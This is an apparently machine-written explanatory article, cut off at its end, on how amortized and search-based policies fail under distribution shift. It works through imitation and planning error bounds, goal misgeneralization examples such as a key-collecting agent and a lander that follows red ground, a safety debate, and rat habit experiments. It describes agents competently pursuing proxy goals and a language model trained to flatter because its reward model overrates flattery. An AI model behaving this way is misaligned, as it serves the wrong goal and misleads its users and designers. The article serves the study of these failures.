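# How amortized and search-based policies fail under distribution shift

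## Two ways to choose an action and two ways to fail

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model working on a task, and its policy is usually a neural network or a program built around several. An amortized policy does most of the computation for choosing an action during training, when it learns a mapping from situations to actions that it later applies directly. A search-based policy does most of it when the agent has to act, by generating possible actions or plans, scoring them and taking the best.

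The difference matters most under distribution shift, when an agent meets situations unlike those in its training. A common and natural expectation is that an amortized policy will then act erratically because none of its learned answers fit, while a search-based policy will keep planning well, though perhaps toward the wrong goal. To test this, we need to be fairly exact about what each kind of policy computes and what counts as failure.

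### The parts of a decision problem

Suppose, for example, that an agent moves through a maze containing keys and locked boxes. Each key opens one box, and the agent earns a point for every box it opens. The state $s$ is the whole situation at one moment, including where the agent stands, which keys it carries, and which boxes remain shut. The action $a$ is the agent's next step. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the number of points the step earns, and a policy $\pi$ gives an action for every state.

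A world model $p(s' \mid s,a)$ predicts the next state $s'$ from the current state $s$ and action $a$. The rules of chess provide this model, but a kitchen robot must learn one from experience, and the learned model will contain errors.

Reward alone is a poor guide from one step to the next, because picking up a key earns nothing. What makes the key worth a detour is the box it will open later, and the notion of value captures this. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the standard definitions, which in the notation used here are

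$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[V^{\pi}(s')\big].$$

$V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total if it starts in $s$, takes action $a$, and then follows $\pi$. A value network is a neural network that estimates one of these quantities without simulating future steps.

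### Solving the case at hand, or fitting a function to solved cases

With a value for every action, the search-based choice is short to write down:

$$a_{\text{search}}(s) = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} Q(s,a).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available actions, and "arg max" means the action that makes the expression largest. The agent solves this problem afresh in each state it encounters. Usually it doesn't have an exact $Q$ to consult, so it looks several steps ahead through its world model. If the model predicts a single next state, the agent looks for the best plan of $H$ actions:

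$$a^{*}_{1:H} = \arg\max_{a_{1:H}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{H+1}), \qquad \text{where } s_{t+1} = p(s_t,a_t).$$

The final term, $V(s_{H+1})$, estimates the return beyond the horizon. The agent typically carries out only the first action of the plan, observes the result, and plans again.

The amortized choice comes in two stages. Training starts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of solved cases, each a state $s$ paired with a good action $a^{*}$, and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a network until its answers match the solutions:

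$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a^{*}) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[L(a^{*}, \pi_{\theta}(s))\big], \qquad a_{\text{amortized}}(s) = \pi_{\theta^{*}}(s).$$

The loss $L$ measures how far the network's answer is from the solution. This approach also uses optimization, but it optimizes the network's parameters and finishes before the agent acts. To choose an action, the agent only evaluates the expression on the right, which takes one pass through a fixed function. AI safety researchers often call the two approaches direct and amortized optimization.

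In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward by trial and error, nobody hands over a file of solved cases. Amos (2025), in *On amortized optimization for RL, Bayesian optimization, and biology*, describes the task there as maximizing $Q$ for every state the agent encounters. A network can learn to predict the maximizing action from the values themselves:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,\pi_{\theta}(s))\big].$$

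The result is again a function that returns an action without comparing alternatives. The distinction between amortized and search-based policies roughly matches the older one between model-free methods, which learn to act without a world model, and model-based methods, which use one to choose actions. The match is inexact because a world model can also help train a policy that then acts without it.

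The main reason to use the mapping is speed. Amos gives an example from statistical inference in which a trained network produced answers to a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. A difference that large can determine whether a method is usable on a robot that needs a new command many times a second. The approach is called "amortized" because training takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over every later use.

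Both training objectives average over $\mathcal{D}$, so they score the network only on states in that dataset. On other states, what the policy does depends on how the network happens to generalize. The search formula contains no such average, which is the reason to hope that search will handle distribution shift better. But it does contain $Q$, or else $p$, $r$ and $V$, and in most modern systems at least one of these is itself a network fitted to a dataset. This kind of search-based policy computes its choice of action instead of learning it, but the quantities in that computation still depend on training data.

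The two policies also differ in whether they use the goal when choosing an action. A "fully amortized" model, in Amos's terminology, has no access to the objective when it produces an answer. Reward shapes such a policy only during training. If opening a box lost a point the next day instead of earning one, the policy would act exactly as before, while a planner that reads its reward function at every step would change course at once. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022), an essay on how reinforcement learning forms behaviour, links amortized training to "cached behaviours", which earned reward in the past and which the agent now repeats.

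### One move of Monte Carlo tree search

Few systems rely only on amortization or only on search. Pure search is infeasible for most interesting problems because the possibilities multiply too quickly. A game with 30 legal moves per position has about 590 trillion continuations ten moves deep. Builders therefore use amortized networks to choose where the search looks and when it stops. Amos uses the term "semi-amortized" for models that combine learned prediction with access to the objective. Game-playing programs are the best-known hybrids of learning and search.

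Programs like DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible future positions one at a time and spends most of its computation on the branches that look good so far. Two networks guide the search. The policy network gives each legal move a prior $P(a)$, an initial estimate of how likely it is to be the right move. The value network rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

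Suppose the program must choose between moves A, B and C, and the policy network gives them priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each round of search, called a simulation, has four steps.

1. **Selection.** Starting from the present position, the program follows the move with the highest score.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a position outside the tree, it adds that position. The rules of the game, serving as world model, say what the position is.
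3. **Evaluation.** The value network rates the new position, so the program need not play the game to its end.
4. **Backup.** The program passes the rating back along the path and updates the average for each move on the way.

The score in the selection step balances what the search has found against what it has yet to examine:

$$\text{score}(a) = \bar{Q}(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

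$\bar{Q}(a)$ is the average rating found behind move $a$ so far, and zero if the search has not tried it. $n(a)$ counts the visits to that move, $N$ counts all visits to the present position including an initial one, and $c$ sets the appetite for exploration. With $c = 1$ and some invented ratings, the first three simulations run like this:

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move followed | Rating of the new position |
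|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.17 | B, then the opponent's reply | +0.3 |

At the start the program has only its priors, so it tries A. The position after A is slightly bad, so A's score drops and the program tries B. By the third simulation the position after B is in the tree, so the program goes a level deeper and applies the same rule from the opponent's side. B's average is now 0.35. The program repeats this for hundreds or thousands of simulations and then plays the move it has visited most often, which is B if the early ratings hold up.

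The policy network alone would have played A, but search changed the choice, as it is meant to. The evaluations behind that change all came from the value network, so if that network misjudges an unfamiliar type of position, the search will favor moves based on the error. The priors can also mislead the search. If the policy network had given C a prior of 0.001, C's score would still be only about 0.03 after 800 visits to other moves, and the program would never have examined C, however strong it was.

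Search can also improve the amortized policy. Programs like AlphaZero train the policy network to predict the visit counts that search produced, so the next search starts from better guesses. The amortized policy therefore stores the results of past searches, which is one reason to treat amortized and search-based policies as two ends of a range.

A policy can search without building a tree. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses the planning agent PlaNet as an illustration. PlaNet learns three models from experience: one to represent the current state, one to predict what follows from each action, and one to predict reward. At each step it generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and refines its plans towards the better sequences. The search is explicit, but the states it searches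 through and the rewards it uses to compare plans come from learned models.

### Four kinds of shift

"Distribution shift" covers changes that have little in common except that they are new to the agent. The maze with keys and boxes can illustrate four of them.

A shift may change only how things look. If someone repaints the maze's walls or swaps the camera, the maze works as before and the same actions remain best. The part of the system that turns raw observations into a state has to handle the change, and an agent that searches needs that part as much as one that doesn't. A planner that mistakes a red key for a patch of wall will plan a route around it, however carefully it searches.

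A change in dynamics alters the consequences of actions. If the floor becomes slippery, a step forward carries the agent two squares instead of one. The amortized policy has learned which actions worked on the old floor. The planner does better if someone gives it the new rules or if it can update its world model after a few slips. Otherwise, it will plan using the old dynamics.

Problems may also grow larger or harder, such as a maze ten times the size or one whose boxes the agent can reach only in a particular order. The planner can respond by extending its horizon or running more simulations, while a fixed network does the same amount of computation however hard the problem is. But searching more also makes the planner rely more on the value network's ratings of positions unlike any in that network's training data.

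The last kind leaves the agent's skills intact but separates the goal from a feature that used to accompany it. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022) with keys and boxes. During training, boxes outnumbered keys, so every key was worth having. In testing, keys outnumbered boxes, and the agent still competently collected many keys, most of which had no box to open. Collecting keys had become a proxy objective, a goal that matched the intended one in training but diverged from it later. While keys were scarce, both goals led to nearly the same behaviour, so the reward gave the agent little information about which one its designers intended.

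These changes can occur together. A bigger maze may well contain spare keys, so when an agent does badly there, an observer has to work out whether the maze's size or the spare keys caused the failure.

### Incompetence, and competence at the wrong thing

Ngo and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a policy that behaves well in training can fail outside it. In a capability failure, which they call capability misgeneralization, the policy acts incompetently. The agent in the maze, for example, bumps into walls or turns in circles, and advances no recognisable goal. In goal misgeneralization, the policy competently advances a high-level goal other than the intended one. The key-collecting agent finds its way around, avoids obstacles and picks up what it seems to be seeking. Deciding whether a policy is acting competently takes a good deal of judgment, and Langosco and colleagues also proposed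 a formal version of the distinction.

Distinguishing the two failures is useful because a remedy for one may worsen the other. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a policy that plans with a learned world model and a learned reward model. A more accurate world model will probably make the policy more competent in new environments. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement could worsen goal misgeneralization, because the policy would plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

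The two kinds of failure also differ in how easily they can be detected. Amos points out that when an amortized model answers badly on unfamiliar cases, one can often detect this by scoring the answer against the objective, and then fall back on a slower solver. This is a sensible safeguard against capability failures, but it catches goal misgeneralization only if the check uses the goal the designers intended. A learned reward model that picked up the proxy will give a high score to a trip to collect a useless key.

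These definitions describe a policy's behaviour rather than how it computes, and behaviour is weak evidence of mechanism. An agent that heads straight for keys may be comparing plans, or it may have a well-generalized habit of approaching keys. The label on the training method doesn't establish the mechanism either. Ngo and colleagues note that a single network trained without any built-in search could represent outcomes and plans implicitly in its weights and activations. Such a network is a learned planner, which would look amortized from outside but do something like search internally.

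So there are two separate questions to ask of any case, and together they make a grid.

| | Capability failure | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|
| **Amortized policy** | The learned mapping returns aimless actions after the walls change colour | A habit of fetching keys runs smoothly in a maze where most keys are useless |
| **Search-based policy** | A planner with an outdated world model makes careful plans that collapse on a slippery floor | A planner with a biased reward model reaches the wrong outcome efficiently |

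The common expectation fills only the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

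## What theory predicts for each kind of policy

The usual prediction is that amortized policies fail through incompetence and search-based policies fail by pursuing the wrong goals. This prediction comes mostly from an argument about what more computing power does for each kind of policy. There are also theorems that bound how much reward an agent can lose when it copies an expert imperfectly or plans with an imperfect model, but they support the prediction less than one might expect, because the bounds for copying and planning are nearly equal.

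### Staying close to past behaviour

A chess program that searches can play extremely well with only the rules and a lot of computation, and it may find moves that no person has ever played. A purely amortized program needs millions of example games. With unlimited computing power, the searching program would find the best move, while the amortized program would perfectly model its examples and so play like a mediocre player if mediocre players had produced them.

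Some AI safety researchers conclude from this difference that a search-based agent's safety depends almost entirely on whether its designers gave it the right objective, because with enough computation it can diverge arbitrarily from anything it did before. They expect an amortized agent to stay near the behaviour in its training data, because learned functions don't generalize reliably very far beyond their examples. Suppose someone asks a language model trained on today's internet for a science textbook from 2100. Its training data contain present-day guesses about the future but no such book, so a better model will produce a more faithful version of those guesses.

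On this view, more data and computation should make an amortized agent safer as long as dangerous behaviour is rare in the dataset. The more closely the network fits the data, the less it can overestimate the probability of dangerous actions. Proponents also expect developers to be able to forecast behaviour on unfamiliar inputs before deployment by using scaling laws, which describe the regular decline in a network's prediction error as the network and its dataset grow.

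The forecasting claim is hard to defend because scaling laws usually describe error on test data that resemble the training data. Critics accept that a larger network will probably do better on unfamiliar data too, but nobody can list all the unfamiliar data a deployed system might encounter, so nobody can plot how error on those data changes with network size.

Critics also object that any behaviour can be described as modelling a distribution. A planner's moves form a distribution, and a network can learn to match it. AlphaZero's policy network does roughly this, so the "past behaviour" it stays close to is that of a search. If developers used unlimited computation to generate experience, the dataset would eventually contain whatever a search could have found, including harmful plans. Removing those plans from the dataset might then be as hard as keeping a search from finding them.

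A developer who has a reward model, a network that scores answers, can use it with a language model in two ways. In search, the language model generates, say, a hundred answers to a question, and the developer delivers the one with the highest score. In amortization, the developer uses the scores to train the language model until a single answer scores well. If the reward model overrates flattery, the trained model will learn to flatter, even though it doesn't compare answers when it responds.

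As defenders of the argument say, the textbook example still rules something out, but staying close to the data is safe only if the data are safe. It also limits only what the agent does, not what happens as a result. For example, an agent that steps forward at the end of a corridor repeats its training behaviour exactly, even if someone has since replaced the floor there with a stairwell.

The proponents also say that training could produce a learned planner, because for some problems the best way for a network to match a set of solutions may be to solve the problems. Observers who mistook this planner for an amortized policy would overestimate its safety and underestimate how well it generalizes. The proponents think such planning is difficult in a network that does a fixed amount of computation per pass. Critics answer that a language model can compute in many steps because it takes its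 own earlier output as input.

### Copying an expert for a hundred steps

The mathematics is clearest for imitation learning, in which a network learns to give the action an expert took in each state the expert visited. The trained network is the simplest kind of amortized policy.

Let the task last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 (ideal) and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the network's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. If the network visited the same states as the expert, $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ would give an average of $T\varepsilon = 0.1$ mistakes per run, or one mistake in every ten runs.

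Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss can be far greater, because the policy's own actions determine which states it will face next. If $J(\pi)$ is the total expected cost of the learned policy and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the expert, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

In the example, the extra cost can reach $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$, out of a possible 100. The worst case arises when all the copying error falls on the first step. An average error of 0.001 over 100 steps then means a 10% chance of a mistake on that step. If the mistake takes the agent somewhere the expert never went, and the agent never returns, it may incur the full cost on all 100 steps. A 10% chance of a cost of 100 is an expected cost of 10.

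The bound is tight, meaning that the loss is this large on some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. For an error rate of 0.001 and a sequence of 100 items, his formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, almost fifty times the 0.1 obtained by multiplying the error rate by the sequence length.

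This theorem gives the expectation about amortized policies a mathematical basis. Small mistakes by the policy are enough to carry it into states where it has no training, even if the maze's appearance and rules stay the same. If some outside change also raises the copying error to 0.01, then $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100 and the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

It is a worst case, though, and much depends on whether mistakes are reversible. Ross and colleagues let $u$ stand for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

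$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon,$$

provided that $\varepsilon$ now measures the error on the states the learner visits, not the expert. If the expert could always recover at a cost of at most 3, the limit in the example would be 0.3 instead of 10. A wrong turn in a building with many connecting corridors costs little. On a cliff path, $u$ may be as large as the whole remaining task, and the bound is quadratic again.

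Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to keep error low on the states the learner itself reaches. The learner acts, the expert labels those states with the correct actions, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. Repeating this adds states reached through the learner's mistakes to the training data. DAgger outperformed earlier approaches in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. It handles shifts caused by the policy's own actions, but not changes that appear only after training, such as a slippery floor, because the expert can't label them.

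Later work has found that how much errors compound depends heavily on the type of action. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), compounding seems fairly mild when an agent chooses among discrete actions, and changing the training loss may even remove the harmful dependence on task length. Compounding is worse with continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies to a joint. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, for a class of simple imitation algorithms, error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For instance, a deviation that grew by 10% per step would be almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

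Longer demonstrations don't remove the problem. The lower bounds in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* hold even if the expert's runs are arbitrarily long, because an expert who stays on course shows little about how to return to it. They also hold for systems that can be controlled smoothly. The remedies in the paper on action chunking therefore add more exploration to the expert's demonstrations and have the learner commit to several actions at a time.

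### Planning with a slightly wrong map

Errors can still compound in search when the agent plans through an imperfect world model. The standard result is the simulation lemma, which bounds the difference between a policy's value in the model and its value in reality. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the existing version for fixed-length tasks and a tighter new one.

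Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest error in the predicted reward for a step. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the largest error in the predicted distribution over next states, which one finds by adding up the differences in probability across all states. If the model puts 0.001 of the probability on the wrong state, then $\varepsilon_T = 0.002$, because the sum counts the probability once where it is missing and once where it is in excess. For a task of $T$ steps, the existing version is

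$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \varepsilon_R T + \varepsilon_T \frac{T(T-1)}{4},$$

where $V$ is the policy's real value and $\hat{V}$ its value in the model. The error grows with the square of the length of the task, as it did for imitation. The reason is similar too: a wrong prediction at one step gives the model a wrong starting point for every later step.

This limits the error in evaluating one plan. A planner compares many plans, and it can choose the wrong one by overrating it or by underrating the best one. Lobel and Parr show that the planner's total loss is at most twice the evaluation error. With 100 steps, exact rewards and $\varepsilon_T = 0.002$, the limit is $2 \times 4.95 = 9.9$, compared with 10 for the imitator.

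The sharper version removes some double counting. The older proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, so over a long task the total can exceed 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the predicted and real distributions still overlap. At least $1 - \varepsilon_T/2$ of the overlap survives each step, which leaves about 90% after 100 steps in the example. Their bound is

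$$|V - \hat{V}| \le T - (1-\varepsilon_R)\,\frac{2}{\varepsilon_T}\Big(1 - \big(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon_T}{2}\big)^T\Big).$$

The table applies these formulas to a 100-step task in which an agent can lose at most 100. "Error per step" means the imitator's chance of taking a wrong action, or the planner's share of misplaced probability. The planner's rewards are exact.

| Error per step | Imitation | Planning, older bound | Planning, sharper bound |
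|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 73 |

For small errors, the guarantees for the two kinds of policy are nearly the same. Search still has an advantage if its model fits the new situation, but searching doesn't by itself stop errors from building up, so practical planning systems usually replan after every action.

The theorems also differ in what they require, even though their numbers are similar. The imitator's error is an average over states the expert visited, so a developer can estimate it from held-out demonstrations. The planner's error has to be small in every state and for every policy. A developer can't check this for states the agent has never entered, which are the states that matter under distribution shift.

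Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the worst-case requirement with average error on the training data. An extra factor then appears. If $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy a planner derives from its model, and $\pi'$ is any policy to compare it with, then

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi') + \varepsilon_{\text{oc}} + \frac{c_{\hat{\pi}} + c_{\pi'}}{2}\,H\,\varepsilon_{\text{prd}}.$$

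Here $\varepsilon_{\text{oc}}$ is how far the planner falls short of $\pi'$ within its own model, and $\varepsilon_{\text{prd}}$ is the model's average error on the data. $H$ depends on how much weight the agent gives to later steps. The extra factor $c$ is the largest ratio of how often a policy takes an action in a state to how often that state-action pair appears in the data.

To see how $c$ affects the bound, suppose each step's cost lies between 0 and 1 and counts 1% less than the step before, so the total is again at most 100 and $H$ is 9,900. Assume an average model error of 0.002 and perfect planning, and compare the planner with the policy that gathered the data, for which $c = 1$. If the planner's policy also had $c = 1$, the bound would allow an extra cost of 19.8. If it entered some situation ten times as often as that situation occurred in the data, the bound would rise to about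 109, which is more than the maximum total cost of 100. If it entered situations that were absent from the data, $c$ would have no limit, and the bound would no longer restrict how much worse the planner could do than the policy it was meant to improve on.

A planner is also likely to enter such situations. Where data are scarce, some of the model's errors will make bad states look good, and a planner searches for states that look good. Ross and Bagnell illustrate this with a simulated helicopter. A model learned from flights close to the desired path is accurate there, but the controller computed from it can steer the helicopter into regions where the model is inaccurate. Unlike an imitator, which reaches unfamiliar states by accident, a planner may choose them because its model is wrong about them. Experiments have measured failures of this type in trained planners.

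The remedy in the 2012 paper resembles DAgger. Half of each new batch of data comes from a good exploration policy and half from running the current planner, which corrects the model in the states the planner tends to visit. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a related version of the simulation lemma, with one term for the model's error on its data and another for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that gathered the data. The second term remains even if the first is reduced to zero.

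All these results are about how much reward an agent loses. They support the idea that search can fail incompetently, since a planner with a bad model may spend a whole run on plans that achieve nothing. They provide very little evidence about the other half of the expectation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

### Why a wrong objective escapes the bounds

In the simulation lemma, reward error appears to matter much less than transition error. Over 100 steps, a reward error of 0.001 at each step adds at most 0.1 to the error in a plan's value, while misplacing 0.001 of the transition probability at each step can add almost 5. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* likewise describes reward error as not severe compared with error in the transition model.

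That is right for small errors spread across many states, but a proxy objective is a different sort of error. Suppose an agent should get 1 point per step for standing beside a coin, and its reward model instead gives 1 point for standing beside a green wall. While the coin is next to the wall, the reward model is perfect. Once someone moves the coin, its error is 1 in the states that matter, as large as it could be. Setting $\varepsilon_R = 1$ in Lobel and Parr's sharper bound removes the second part of the formula and leaves

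$$|V - \hat{V}| \le T.$$

The agent may lose its entire return. Lobel and Parr note the same result for discounted rewards, because with an error of 1 the two reward functions can be completely different, and the limit on the loss is then the whole return. This limit no longer depends on $\varepsilon_T$, so even a perfect world model would not improve the guarantee.

The bound shows only that a better world model may fail to help. Ngo and colleagues' argument about biased reward models implies that a better world model can also make matters worse.

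Measuring the reward error during training doesn't help either. The coin and the wall are together in every training maze, so the measured error is zero. An imitator that has learned "go to the wall" also copies every training action correctly, because an expert who walks to the coin also walks to the wall. After the coin moves, the imitator's copying error may be close to 1, but a policy that turns in circles may have a similar error. If neither reaches the coin, they lose the same reward, and the bounds can't distinguish them.

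A theorem about wrong goals has to consider how training selects a policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives under shifts that separate a proxy from the intended goal. The usual objective is to maximize expected value, which is the policy's average reward. In practice, training finds a policy that is only close to the best, and the paper proves that such a policy can still exhibit goal misgeneralization.

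Suppose one training maze in a thousand has the coin away from the green wall, and reaching the coin earns 1 point. A policy that always goes to the wall averages 0.999. If training can settle on any policy within 0.01 of the best average, it may settle on this one. The rare mazes contain all the information needed to tell the two goals apart, but failing them lowers the average by only 0.001.

Minimax regret training evaluates a policy by its highest regret in any maze, where regret is the difference between the best achievable reward in that maze and the reward the policy gets. The wall-seeking policy has a regret of 1 whenever the coin is elsewhere, however rare such mazes are, so it can't be within 0.01 of the best possible worst case. The paper proves that every approximately optimal policy under this objective avoids goal misgeneralization. Training must include at least one maze that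 separates the coin from the wall, and finding the equivalent of that maze may be the difficult part in real applications.

Neither result depends on whether the policy searches. A policy that walks to the wall out of habit and a planner that seeks the wall get the same average reward in training and have the same regret in the revealing mazes. According to this theory, wrong goals come from what training rewards and how rarely it distinguishes between the alternative goals, so an amortized policy can acquire a wrong goal as a planner can.

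### The coin and the green wall

A slightly larger version of this maze shows how hard it is to work back from a failure to its cause. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor. In training, a coin always lies at the right end, beside a green wall, and the agent earns a point for reaching it. Four policies do this perfectly:

- **A** has stored the rule "go right".
- **B** plans a route to the green wall.
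- **C** plans a route to the coin.
- **D** also plans a route to the coin, but its map is out of date and will not show any new barrier.

B and C have correct maps, and all the planners can see where the coin and the wall are. The maze then changes in one of three ways: someone moves the coin to the left end, blocks the corridor on the right but leaves a detour to the right end open, or does both.

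| Policy | Coin moved left | Right side blocked, detour open | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: "go right" | Reaches the wall, misses the coin | Stuck at the barrier | Stuck at the barrier |
| **B**: seeks green | Reaches the wall, misses the coin | Takes the detour, gets the coin | Takes the detour to the wall, misses the coin |
| **C**: seeks the coin | Goes left, gets the coin | Takes the detour, gets the coin | Goes left, gets the coin |
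| **D**: seeks the coin, old map | Goes left, gets the coin | Stuck at the barrier | Goes left, gets the coin |

Moving the coin doesn't distinguish A from B, because both walk directly to the green wall. An observer would probably describe both as pursuing the wrong goal, although A has no representation of a goal and compares no routes. Researchers have run a similar test in the video game CoinRun. A result like the one in the first column is evidence of goal misgeneralization, but it doesn't show which mechanism produced the behavior.

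Blocking the corridor distinguishes A from B, because B finds the detour, but it doesn't distinguish A from D. Both stop at the barrier, A because it has only one rule and D because its plan still goes through the blocked corridor. An observer who took this failure as proof of an amortized policy would be wrong about D. If D could correct its map after hitting the barrier, it would soon take the detour and look like C.

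B also gets the coin when the corridor is blocked, because the coin is still beside the wall, so a developer who tested only for obstacles would think B was aligned. Running the first two tests on the same agent distinguishes the four policies, but only because the example allows no others. A fifth policy with two stored rules, "go right" and "if blocked, follow the detour", would match B in every column without planning.

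With both changes in place, A and B behave as the common expectation predicts. A's stored rule fails at the barrier, and B's planner travels efficiently to the wrong place. The rest of the table fits this expectation less well, because A also produces goal misgeneralization without search, and D produces a capability failure even though it uses search.

B also illustrates how a better world model can let an agent with the wrong goal do more harm. If B has the same outdated map as D and the maze has both changes, B gets stuck at the barrier. With a corrected map, it reaches the green wall. It scores zero either way, but if something fragile stood beside the wall, B could break it only with the corrected map.

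### A lander that follows red ground

Policy A is so simple that one might doubt whether "competent" is the right word for it. A better example, from a debate among AI safety researchers, is a lunar lander in a simulation. During training, the landing pad is always red. What really marks it is a pair of flags, one on each side, but colour predicts the pad equally well, and the lander picks up on colour. Its policy is a short list of cases:

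| Observation | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| Red ground to the left | 45% | 50% |
| Red ground to the right | 50% | 45% |
| Red ground directly below | 35% | 35% |

Programmers call this a switch statement. The agent checks which case it is in and runs the matching instructions, without predicting outcomes or comparing plans. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander will correct its course, descend steadily and land in the crater.

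This is goal misgeneralization by the behavioural definition, even though the policy contains no search. The lander can be described as mistaken about where the pad is or as having the goal of reaching red ground, but nothing in the list corresponds to either description. More information about the terrain wouldn't help, since the lander already detects the red area correctly. This thought experiment can't show how often training produces such policies, but it refutes the claim that competent pursuit of a wrong goal requires search.

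Some researchers who worry mainly about search accept the example but doubt its importance. They think an agent whose abilities are robust enough to pose a serious risk will still need some form of optimization. A list of cases works for landing because there are only a few cases. An agent that has to deal with people who are trying to stop it, or with problems nobody anticipated, can't have a stored response for each. Another participant pointed to human evolution, arguing that if bundles of habits worked as well as comparing possible actions, it is hard to see why humans came to compare them. This reply is a conjecture about very capable systems, and its main proponent was quite uncertain about it. If it is correct, lander-like policies can still exist, but there is a limit to how dangerous they can become.

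The defender of the example answered that the list of cases could call much more powerful routines, such as a program that proves theorems or one that finds the fastest route to Paris. Critics correctly objected that finding the fastest route is already search, and the defender conceded that some of the routines would search. But the outer list could still call the wrong routine because of something like the colour of the ground, even if each routine solved its own problem correctly.

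Under that answer, the dangerous version of the lander now includes search, so it doesn't refute the claim that serious danger needs optimization somewhere in the system. It does show that the wrong goal need not be an objective inside the search. An amortized rule can select the wrong target and a planner can then pursue it, so the failure combines the rule's mistake with the planner's competence.

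The two sides also disagreed about whether such an agent has an objective. The critics considered the lander with powerful routines an optimizer whose objective changes from case to case, and they saw nothing unnatural in that. The defender compared it to a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One can invent a quantity that this person is maximizing, as one could for a pocket calculator, but it will only restate the instruction.

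The disagreement matters in practice because some proposals for making AI systems safe involve looking inside a network for its objective. The critics thought that a fixed list of cases would be fairly easy to read, but that a list the agent's own optimization keeps changing would be hard. The defender worried about tools that assume there is a single objective. Applied to the more capable lander, such a tool might find several route planners that all work correctly, but miss the rule that sends one of them to the crater.

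## Habits and plans in animals and people

Watching an agent walk down a corridor doesn't reveal whether it is planning, and the same is true of watching a rat press a lever for food. The rat may press because it expects a pellet and wants one, or because the sight of the lever now triggers the movement. Psychologists developed a way to distinguish these explanations long before deep learning. They change the conditions after the animal has learned, give it no chance to practise under the new ones, and see whether its behaviour changes anyway.

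### Making the food unwanted

The standard test is outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson developed with hungry rats around 1980. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure.

1. **Training.** A hungry rat learns that pressing a lever produces food pellets.
2. **Devaluation.** Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unwanted, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by pairing them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
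3. **Test.** The rat goes back to the lever and can press as often as it likes, but no pellets arrive.

Withholding the pellets is essential because otherwise the rat would get something unpleasant straight after each press, and trial and error would soon weaken even a pure habit. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two facts it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now bad. Any animal will press less when food stops coming, so experimenters compare pressing for the devalued food with pressing for food that is still wanted.

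Suppose a pellet was worth 1 to the rat during training and is worth 0 after the nausea. A cached value for pressing the lever stays at 1, because the rat hasn't pressed it since training. A planner predicts that pressing will bring a pellet and checks what a pellet is worth now, so it assigns pressing a value of 0.

After moderate training, rats pressed less for the devalued food, so they were using what they knew about its current value. After extensive training they kept pressing, and Dickinson and his colleagues concluded that overtraining had turned the action into a habit.

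The overtrained rat keeps performing a well-practised action that no longer has a purpose, much as a fully amortized policy would keep opening boxes after doing so began to lose points. The rat's behaviour stays orderly, which counts against the idea that cached behaviour must become disorganized when circumstances change. But the lever and the chamber look just as they did in training, so the experiment shows what a habit does when its stored value is out of date and gives little evidence about what it does in unfamiliar surroundings.

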